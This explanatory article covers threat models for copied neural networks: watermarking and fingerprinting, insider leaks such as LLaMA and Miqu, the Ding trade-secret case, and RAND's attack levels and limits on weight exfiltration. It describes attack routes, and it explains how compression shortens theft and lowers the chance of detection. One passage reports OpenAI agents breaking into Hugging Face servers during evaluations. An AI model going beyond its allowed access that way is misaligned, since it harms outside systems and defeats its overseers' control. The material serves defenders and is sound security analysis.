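# Threat models for neural network plagiarism: insider leaks, malware and cloned prediction services

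## What a threat model for a copied neural network specifies

Neural network plagiarism is the unauthorised copying of a trained neural network, usually to offer it as a rival product or service. An employee may leak the network, an intruder may steal it, a customer may pass it on in breach of a licence, or an outsider may build an imitation from its answers. Owners who suspect copying have trouble proving it because they can usually see the rival's service but not the network behind it. Work on the problem starts from a threat model, a computer security term for an explicit statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker holds and can do, and what the defender can observe. This matters because a test that detects copies under one threat model can miss them, or implicate an innocent party, under another.

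### What there is to copy

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. A typical unit has its own set of numbers, called weights. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by one of these weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a further non-linear step. The plan of layers and connections is the architecture, and a trained model consists of its architecture and weights. The model computes f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as a photograph, and θ is all the weights. In an image classifier, f(x; θ) is a list of probabilities, one for each label in a fixed set, and the label with the highest probability is the answer.

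Training is the search for a good θ. A program repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the predictions fall from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. People must first gather and label the data, and they usually try many architectures and settings before one works well. Google's image classifier Inception v4 is small by today's standards, but training it on millions of images took several days to several weeks on multiple graphics processors, according to the IBM patent *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

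*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) splits machine learning into two algorithms. Train, which can consult the correct labels, outputs a model M, which is a string of bits. Classify takes M and an input x and returns a label. All the resource-intensive work happens in Train. Anyone who holds M can run Classify, and M is as easy to copy as any other file of its size. Ordinary software is also easy to copy, but according to *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), its makers can enforce licences and access controls more easily than the makers of networks, which are usually distributed as weight files.

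An owner can keep a model's file private and sell only its predictions. In such a prediction service, a customer sends an input, such as a photograph, over the network and gets back a label, sometimes with probabilities. The weights, architecture and training data stay hidden. Someone who can read the weights has white-box access to the model, while someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs has black-box access. A plagiarist can hide a copy in the same way, by running it behind their own prediction service, which leaves the original owner with only black-box access to it, like any other customer.

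Suppose a company trains a classifier that names the vehicle in a photograph, and sells its predictions. Months later, a rival opens a service that uses the same labels, is about as accurate and misclassifies some of the same photographs. The rival may be running a derived model, which is one made from the company's weights or, on some definitions, from its model's predictions. Or the rival may have trained an independent model on similar public photographs, in which case some resemblance would be unsurprising. Below, the company is the owner, the rival is the suspect, and whoever tests the accusation is the verifier, who may be the owner, a hired third party or a court.

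A verifier looks for two main forms of evidence. One is a watermark, which the owner deliberately puts into the model before it leaves their control, to recognise copies later. In Gu and colleagues' example, the owner trains the network to answer "airplane" whenever a picture of a car has the word TEST written across it. A network developed independently would not be expected to make that mistake.

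A fingerprint is a distinctive property that the model already has. In *LiteGuard* (2026), for instance, the owner constructs inputs that draw unusual responses from the original model, then checks whether the suspect's service responds similarly. Because this doesn't change the model, an owner can use fingerprints even after releasing a model without a watermark. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that watermarking is of little help in that situation.

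### Three formulations from 2018

The first explicit threat models for a plagiarised service appeared about a year after the idea of marking a neural network. Researchers at KDDI Research and Japan's National Institute of Informatics had published a watermark in April 2017, but the verifier had to read the suspect model's weights to find it. In 2018 three groups took different approaches to the problem.

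Jialong Zhang and colleagues at IBM presented their version at a security conference in a paper called *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*. Four of them filed the patent application that June, and the patent has a passage headed "Threat Model". There are two parties in it. An owner O has a model m for a certain task, and a suspect S sets up a service t′ from a model m′. The two services perform about equally:

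t ≈ t′

The patent uses the letter t for both the owner's task and the service that performs it. The owner wants to know whether t′ comes from m. Gu and colleagues assume that S will not publish the details of m′, so the owner has to find out through black-box access. They also assume that S may modify m′, as long as t′ still performs about as well as t.

The condition t ≈ t′ compares performance, which the owner of the vehicle classifier can measure by sending the rival a few thousand photographs. A competent independent model would also meet this condition, so meeting it does not show that the model was copied. The condition identifies the cases worth pursuing, since a copy that had lost its accuracy would hardly compete with the original. The accusation itself concerns m and m′, which the owner cannot compare directly. The patent treats the service as plagiarised if m is "equivalent" to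 m′, but equivalence cannot mean identical weights, since S is free to change them. The patent leaves open how much of m has to survive in m′.

Only the story before the formal statement describes how S got the model. In it, a competitor obtains the network "perhaps via an insider who leaks the model, malware, fraud, or other improper means". The formal statement includes O, S, the two models and the two services, but no term for how one model became the other.

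Leaving out the route helps an owner who finds a suspicious service, because they may not know how the model got there and so couldn't use a test that required proof of a break-in. It also lets one test cover both the leaking employee and the malware, since both can deliver the same file. Gu and colleagues broaden the formulation further by letting "ownership" mean provenance alone, without a legal right, so long as the first party has the greater interest in the model.

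The drawback becomes clear once "other improper means" covers more than copying a file. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* reports that the method does not work on offline models and does not protect against someone who reconstructs a model by querying its prediction service. In the second case, m′ may never have contained the owner's weights. *VeriDIP* (2023) makes the connection explicit in its threat model, where outsiders use extraction and distillation to train an imitation on the original's answers, and insiders, who have full access, fine-tune or prune the original itself. The route therefore largely determines what kind of object the verifier is looking for.

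How a model was stolen also affects what the suspect may know. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) lists insider attacks among the ways of stealing a model, but its whole test assumes that the thief cannot access a private set of evidence kept by the owner. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder who stole one weight file, but much less safe for an engineer who helped to train the network and may have had access to the evidence.

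Comparing m with m′ cannot settle the further question of permission, which is where Adi and colleagues begin. They consider a market in which vendors sell trained networks, and a customer might resell a network or distribute it beyond the terms of the licence. This customer has the file legitimately, can inspect every weight and may have good reasons to train the network further, so the wrong is in the later distribution or resale.

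Adi and colleagues define security through games, as cryptographers do. In the main game, the attacker receives the watermarked model, knows the marking algorithm but not the secret key, and has limited computing time. The attacker wins by producing a model that is about as accurate as the original but fails the ownership test. In discussing the underlying technique, they exclude two kinds of attacker: one who submits a very inaccurate model, which is "of no use in practice", and one with unlimited computing power and unlimited access to correct labels, who can simply train a new model. The second exclusion matters because plagiarism is worth defending against only where copying a model takes fewer resources than training one, and a suspect with the resources to train a model has at least a more plausible claim to have done so.

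*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018), a watermarking system from the University of California San Diego, assumes a different kind of distribution, in which owners share models voluntarily through public collections, such as the Model Zoo for the software library Caffe, but want to keep their copyright. The owner watermarks the model before releasing it. Someone who knows the watermarking method but not the owner's keys may then fine-tune the model (train it further), prune it (cut away weights to make it smaller), or write a new watermark over the old one.

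DeepSigns covers white-box and black-box settings, depending on whether the model's internals are public, but the distinction is not always clear. One version puts the mark in the activations, the intermediate values that the layers pass to each other, and the owner reads it by querying the remote service and collecting those values. An ordinary prediction service returns only final answers, so using this version on the vehicle classifier's rival would need more openness than Gu and colleagues considered realistic. The owner would have to use the separate version that marks the output layer.

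The three formulations differ in how the rival service got the model file. For the IBM group, the suspect should never have had it. For Adi and colleagues, the suspect bought it or got it from someone who did, and for the San Diego group, the suspect may have downloaded it when it was publicly available. A watermark test might give the same result in all three cases, even though the owner would have a different complaint in each.

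### The five assumptions

These formulations differ on five points, which later threat models also have to specify, explicitly or implicitly: how the suspect got the model, how m′ relates to m, what access the verifier has, what performance the copy must keep, and whether the parties are honest.

The *route* by which the adversary obtains the model is still the element most often left vague. *LiteGuard* describes an adversary who gains unauthorised access "e.g., via model theft", and *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* describes one who has "illicitly obtained" a copy. Both then move on to the rival's online service without further detail about the theft, much as the IBM group did in 2018.

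On *relation* the current literature is more careful, though it does not agree. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) counts a suspect model as derived if some transformation T turns the source model into it:

M_t = T(M_s)

Here M_s is the source model (our m) and M_t is the suspect model (our m′). The examples given for T are fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) and merging with other models. Suppose the vehicle classifier's rival never saw the weights, but trained a new network from scratch on labels that the owner's service had returned. Whether this is plagiarism depends on the definition chosen beforehand. *VeriDIP* treats it as model stealing. *Membership is Ownership* limits its threat model to altered copies of stolen weights and examines distillation only as a boundary case. Under the definition with T, the answer depends on how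 broadly one reads "transformation".

*Access* depends on who the verifier is as much as on the technology. An owner acting alone can usually only query the suspect model, because a suspect who denies the accusation is unlikely to hand over the weights. The IBM researchers told CIO Dive that even queries may be impossible when a network sits so deep inside a product that nobody outside can submit inputs to it. A court is in a stronger position. In *Membership is Ownership*, the verifier is a judge or court with white-box access to both models, and *MOVE* (2022) imagines an official arbitration body that could require a company to produce its model file. No such body existed when *MOVE* appeared, so its assumption was partly a hope that one would be created. A dispute might also start with suspicion based on black-box queries and move to white-box proof later.

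The *performance* condition is the t ≈ t′ of the IBM formulation, which doesn't specify how close the two values must be. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an attack fails if it "dramatically lowers" the model's normal accuracy, which is no more exact. If the owner's classifier gets 90 photographs in 100 right, a copy that gets 89 right is plainly a successful theft, and one that gets 30 right is not. The performance budget, the largest loss at which a copy still counts as a successful theft, lies somewhere between these two. The choice of budget affects the test, since a suspect who can accept a larger loss of accuracy can change more of the model.

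A threat model also specifies which parties are assumed to be honest. The IBM formulation assumes that O is the owner, and only S is under suspicion. Adi and colleagues allow for an attacker who tries to convince a third party that someone else's model is theirs. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term "accuser" rather than "owner", which leaves open whether the claim is true. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) requires the procedure to reject evidence fabricated by a malicious claimant, but assumes that the authority running the test is trustworthy. The simpler of the two verification procedures that Adi and colleagues describe also relies on a trusted third party, because the owner shows them the secret keys and the proof holds only as long as they are honest and keep the keys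 secret.

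## Leaks by employees, contractors and licensed recipients

People with legitimate access to a model can take it out of its owner's control without breaking in. Engineers load the weights to improve them, contractors may query an unreleased model to evaluate it, and customers who run the model on their own hardware need the whole file. File permissions control who can open the weights, but someone who can load them into a program can usually also save a copy elsewhere. The copy works as well as the original, which stays in place, so the owner may not notice the leak.

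An insider here is anyone who has permission to use a model or its documents for one purpose and uses them for another. This includes both the reselling customer in Adi and colleagues' threat model and the leaking employee in the IBM patent. The insider's job matters less for a later ownership test than what they pass on. They may pass on the weights, access to a running model whose weights stay on the owner's machines, or the methods, designs and engineering knowledge that went into building the model.

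### Leaked weights: LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Researchers had to apply for the files, and Meta approved them case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to remove.

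Leaked files of this kind are easy to identify. The owner can compute a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one bit changes. If the leaked file and the original have the same checksum, they are almost certainly identical. But if every approved researcher received the same file, a match doesn't reveal who leaked it. Checksums also don't help against a rival who runs the weights behind a prediction service.

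In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without explaining where it came from. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as a prediction service. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer had leaked the model. Mensch said the file was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had released under a more open licence than its predecessor, LLaMA. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but didn't demand that Hugging Face take it down.

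A checksum would not have identified Miqu from the full-precision original, because quantisation rewrites every number in the file. In a simple version of the technique, a program picks a step size s and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of s:

ŵ = s·q, where q is the whole number nearest to w/s

The file then needs to store only the small whole numbers q and a few step sizes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the largest of the Miqu files was under 50 gigabytes. Each weight changes by at most s/2, so someone with both sets of weights would still see that one came from the other. But they would have to compare Miqu with the right original, which was an old model and not necessarily the one Mistral was selling at the time. A comparison with Llama 2 might also show that the models are related, for legitimate reasons.

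Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it helped Mistral trace the leak. The public evidence was a resemblance between the models' answers and, later, Mistral's own statement. The Miqu case shows that a customer's employee can leak a watermarked model. Because nobody contested Mistral's account, it does not show how useful the watermark would have been as evidence in a dispute.

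Neither leak involved an employee taking the weights of a closed frontier model, that is, one of the most capable models of its time, with weights the developer shares with no one outside the company. As of early December 2026, no insider theft of this kind has been publicly documented. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the files in public. A thief who used the weights privately, or sold them to one buyer, would have every reason to keep quiet, and a developer that discovered the theft might not disclose it.

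### Access without a copy: Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. The report relied on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account.

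One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model did contract work for the company, but that alone did not get the group in. The group also guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The case is hard to classify because it combined an insider's legitimate access with guesswork and information stolen from another company.

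The Fortune article describes people using the model, although its headline says that the group "leaked" it. They could send prompts and read the answers, much as an authorised tester could, and none of these reports says that they obtained the weights. If Anthropic cut off their access, they would keep any answers they had saved but would have no model to run, whereas someone with the leaked LLaMA files can run and alter that model indefinitely. Saved answers can help to train an imitation, but there is no report that this group did so. Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

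Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A rough calculation supports this. If each of N people independently has a probability p of misusing their access, the chance that at least one of them does so is

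1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 3,000 people independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 95 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but vetting each person carefully may not be enough once the group is large. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but the article offers no evidence for that.

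### Documents: the case of Linwei Ding

The AI insider case with the fullest public record involved documents. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

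During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Zhisuan also proposed to train large AI models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

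The case concerned secrets about the infrastructure used to train and run models, rather than model weights. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the systems around them, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Nobody could have loaded these files and got a working classifier or chatbot.

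On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer's argument to the jury about the documents: "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them."

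Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts on which he had been convicted. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft from the case as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Chhabria upheld the seven trade-secret counts, each of which carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

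On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today.

The US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities on 19 October. One of the four was MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and the other three had links to it. Americans may not invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to Voice of America (2026). The State Department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected the next day, saying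 the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

None of these accounts identifies a rival service or a model that Zhisuan trained with Google's methods. In the IBM formulation, the case therefore has an owner and a suspect but no m′. The jury could still convict because theft of trade secrets does not require the thief to have built anything.

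### Why know-how is harder to contain

A company can log and search for files like Ding's, but much of what a developer knows isn't in files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines this problem and extends RAND's 2024 framework for protecting weights. It defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new network architecture, a better way to clean training data, and a method of making a finished model run faster.

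A company can block many kinds of attack on its weights by keeping them on a few guarded servers and forbidding copies on laptops. It cannot confine an idea this way, because an idea can be stored in many forms. A training method, for example, may exist as code on several computers, as a design document, in chat messages and in the memories of the people who developed it, and each of these offers a different way to steal it.

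Insights are also harder to protect than weights because they are much smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition of an insight allows for one that a person could explain in a 30-minute call, which is about 4,500 words, or 27 kilobytes of text. The weights of the largest LLaMA model take up 130 gigabytes, nearly five million times as much. A company might spot that much data leaving its network, but it has little chance of spotting a conversation at a conference. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to pass on. The experts whom RAND consulted pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

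Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways in which an adversary might acquire such knowledge. They took 38 from the earlier work on weights and added six:

- knowledge that former employees take with them
- elicitation, in which someone draws out secrets through apparently innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
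- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives secrets away

Most of the additions work because people can see, hear, remember and repeat an idea, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

The list draws partly on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed remotely. They considered five levels of adversary, from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a leading state with up to $1 billion for a single operation. They rated human intelligence threats, such as bribery and elicitation, and other risks from weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible at every level. Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence first among their concerns. Former employees were among the risks that even the weakest adversary could exploit, which makes sense because the adversary needs hardly any technical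 skill if someone else already has the knowledge.

These ratings are informed opinion about which attacks are feasible, and do not measure how often they happen. Most of the experts worked in security, three specialised in human intelligence attacks, and only one was an AI researcher, so a different group might have ranked the risks differently. The comparison with weights depends less on the ratings, because it follows from where knowledge is kept and how little of it someone needs to take.

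Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment of Ding as their example of the risk from former employees, but the case is a loose fit. Ding copied the material while still working at Google, and he took documents rather than just memories. Some of those documents also described chips, while the RAND definition of insights excludes computing power. The case shows that a trusted employee can remove secrets in bulk, but an engineer who changes jobs with no files and remembers what worked is a harder problem.

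The main recommended defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the knowledge they need. At the middle of five security levels, which is meant to stop insiders as well as organised criminals, a company would also monitor employees' behaviour, ban removable storage and restrict screen capture. One level up, it would plant misinformation in "canary traps". In the classic version, each recipient of a document gets a slightly different text, so that a leaked copy points to the person who leaked it. A separate watermark for each customer could do roughly the same for weights, but canary traps fail if the leaker passes on the idea in their own words. The top level adds a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Experts disagreed about whether the benefits of such measures justified the damage to productivity and collaboration.

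A stolen training method is also less useful on its own than a stolen weight file, which can be run straight away, because applying the method takes enough computing power, data and skilled staff to train a model. However, a good method can improve every model its new holder trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

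### How each leak relates m′ to m

When weights leak, the suspect starts with an exact copy. If θ stands for the original's weights and θ′ for the suspect's, then θ′ = θ until the suspect changes something. Even after further training, the two can remain easy to compare. The academic group that made Vicuna, a chatbot that they fine-tuned from LLaMA in 2023, could not freely redistribute LLaMA's weights under Meta's licence. They published the differences instead:

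Δ = θ′ − θ

Anyone who had LLaMA could recover Vicuna by adding Δ to LLaMA's weights. This worked because fine-tuning had kept LLaMA's basic structure, so the two models' weights corresponded.

However, an employee may take an earlier version of the model than the one the owner later sells. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can be among the less secure places where secrets accumulate. If the owner adds a watermark only at the end of training, an earlier checkpoint will not contain it. The leaked weights may still be similar enough to the owner's to show a connection, but only if the owner has kept the earlier versions for comparison. For this kind of leak, m has to mean all of the owner's saved models, not just the latest release.

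Leaked access to a model does not create a copy of it. If the group that reached Mythos had sold its access to others, each answer would still have come from Anthropic's own model, and there would have been no separate m′. A black-box watermark test on the resold service could come back positive, but that would not prove that the weights had been stolen. The owner's records of who was using the model would be better evidence of what had happened.

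A rival can use leaked know-how to build a model that contains none of the original's weights. If Zhisuan had trained a network with Google's methods, it would normally have started from its own random weights and ended with weights that did not match Google's. The network would contain no watermark from Google and would count as an independent model under the usual definition, because its makers used neither the weights nor the outputs of Google's model. An accurate ownership test should therefore not identify it as a copy. Google could still have a claim, because trade-secret law concerns how someone obtained the information, but the evidence would be copied documents and upload records rather than anything in the model.

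## Theft by malware, stolen credentials and extraction from devices

Outsiders don't have permission to open a model's weights, so they need to gain access to a machine that holds the weights in readable form and then copy them elsewhere. For the largest models, moving the copy can be harder than gaining access because the file is so big. When an owner puts a small model inside a phone app, everyone who installs the app receives the file.

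### How outsiders reach the weights

A large model's weights are normally stored on the servers that train or run it. An intruder may get into one of these servers, or into an employee's computer that connects to them, by exploiting a software flaw and running malware, a program that works for the attacker. Some flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but old flaws also work on machines that nobody has updated. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the password manager company LastPass, where a breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had become available.

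An intruder with a stolen password or key may not need malware, because the system treats them as the credential's owner and gives them the same access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on Anthropic's report, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key in April 2026 that let them query the company's models but not access the weights. To copy the weights, they would have needed the credentials of a person or program with access to the files.

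Developers also depend on software and equipment made by others, so an attacker who compromises a supplier can reach its customers through an update or component they trust. The experts consulted by Nevo and colleagues estimated that organised criminals had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to an ordinary technology company's weights this way, and that well-funded states had a chance of more than 80 per cent.

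RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories, which also include some routes open to insiders:

- running unauthorised code, including malware
- using credentials that the attacker has stolen, guessed or tricked someone into revealing
- undermining the access control system, for example through a flaw in its encryption
- getting around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
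- attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software or imitating a model from its answers
- reaching isolated networks, tapping communications or picking up signals that equipment gives off
- entering buildings or handling the hardware
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

An attacker often needs only one weak point, so a developer cannot make up for neglecting one category of defense by spending more on another. For example, strong passwords do not protect a forgotten backup on a poorly guarded server.

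An intruder can now be an AI agent rather than a person. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios, the agents also accessed production credentials and some internal data, but the article does not list model weights among what they accessed.

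### RAND's levels of attacker and security

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC) by the resources behind a single operation. Each has a matching security level (SL), which describes a system that should withstand attackers at that level.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 likely stops them |
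| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3, cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

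Nevo and colleagues put insiders and criminal groups at the same level because robust defences against each cost about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Insiders have far less money and expertise than criminal groups, but their access makes up for it.

The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 at each level of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation would get the attacker closer to the weights, though not necessarily steal them. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scheme generally adds defences against a vector at the first level where its score rises above 1. Side-channel attacks, which pick up physical signals from equipment, score 1 for the three weakest levels of attacker, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. SL4 therefore includes protection against the simplest of these attacks, and SL5 adds more advanced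 measures, such as deliberate noise.

The higher levels require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where a product needs them. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community.

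The scores are rough averages of opinions from interviews with 31 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some argued that SL3 would stop everyone, while others argued that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public cases cannot easily settle this disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

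The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, so they do not estimate the chance of theft from a well-defended AI laboratory. The attacker levels depend on people, time and money, so they may become harder to apply as AI agents take over some of the work. An amateur with capable agents could stay within the OC1 budget and still do more than RAND's experts expected of an amateur in 2024.

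### What laboratories have reported

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 comes from the company's own policy and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic said its purpose was to protect model weights from non-state attackers. The measures include limits on outgoing network traffic, control over what software staff computers can run, and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions.

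*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. The company said no frontier developer, itself included, could withstand such attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights but redacted caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well those six work. It also expected thieves to have more reason to steal the weights as developers make it harder to imitate models from their answers.

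Outside assessments are similar. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a December 2026 Financial Times report cited security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, who placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3). The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. A rating just below SL3 would fit Anthropic's own description, since SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. But outsiders cannot check the rating, because the sources are anonymous and the companies' accounts are partly redacted.

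An intruder can also steal useful information without accessing the model's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology.

### How long it takes to move the weights

An intruder who has reached the weights over a network still has to send them out. The transfer time in seconds is

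T = 8Pb / R

where P is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes that each one takes up, and R is the transfer rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, which many home connections can match, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days.

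The same two rates give very different protection to smaller things:

| What leaves the network | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A file the size of the largest Miqu leak | 50 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Inception v4, with about 43 million weights at four bytes each | 170 megabytes | 14 seconds | 23 minutes |
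| A written account of a 30-minute conversation | 27 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

A strict limit on outgoing traffic could delay the theft of a frontier model for months, but it would barely slow the theft of an ordinary image classifier or a training method. Anthropic uses such limits for this reason. In describing its ASL-3 measures, it said that it could detect and block unusual traffic, and that it hoped eventually to set limits low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

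Delay is useful only if someone is looking for the intruder. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this by assuming that the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day. A transfer that takes T days then goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)^T

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 2 per cent, a thief who needs 22 hours has about a 98 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 93 days has about a 15 per cent chance. The daily risk would vary in practice, but the formula shows how even weak monitoring becomes effective over a long transfer. Brown and colleagues also found that compressing the weights could cut the time from months to days. At six days, the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to about 89 per cent, so a developer cannot rely on the file's original size when setting a limit.

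A developer also can't set the output limit as low as it likes, because a prediction service has to send answers to its customers. A limit of one megabit per second allows about 20 answers of 1,000 words each second, which might suit an internal research tool but not a service with millions of users or one that generates video. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND nevertheless included hardware-enforced output limits in SL4. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a limit disrupts legitimate use more when a system has to send more data.

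One way to guard the remaining traffic is to check its content. One measure in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is a rule that a message may leave the server only in reply to an incoming request. A verification system then checks whether the replies look like genuine model output, since an intruder might hide stolen data in them.

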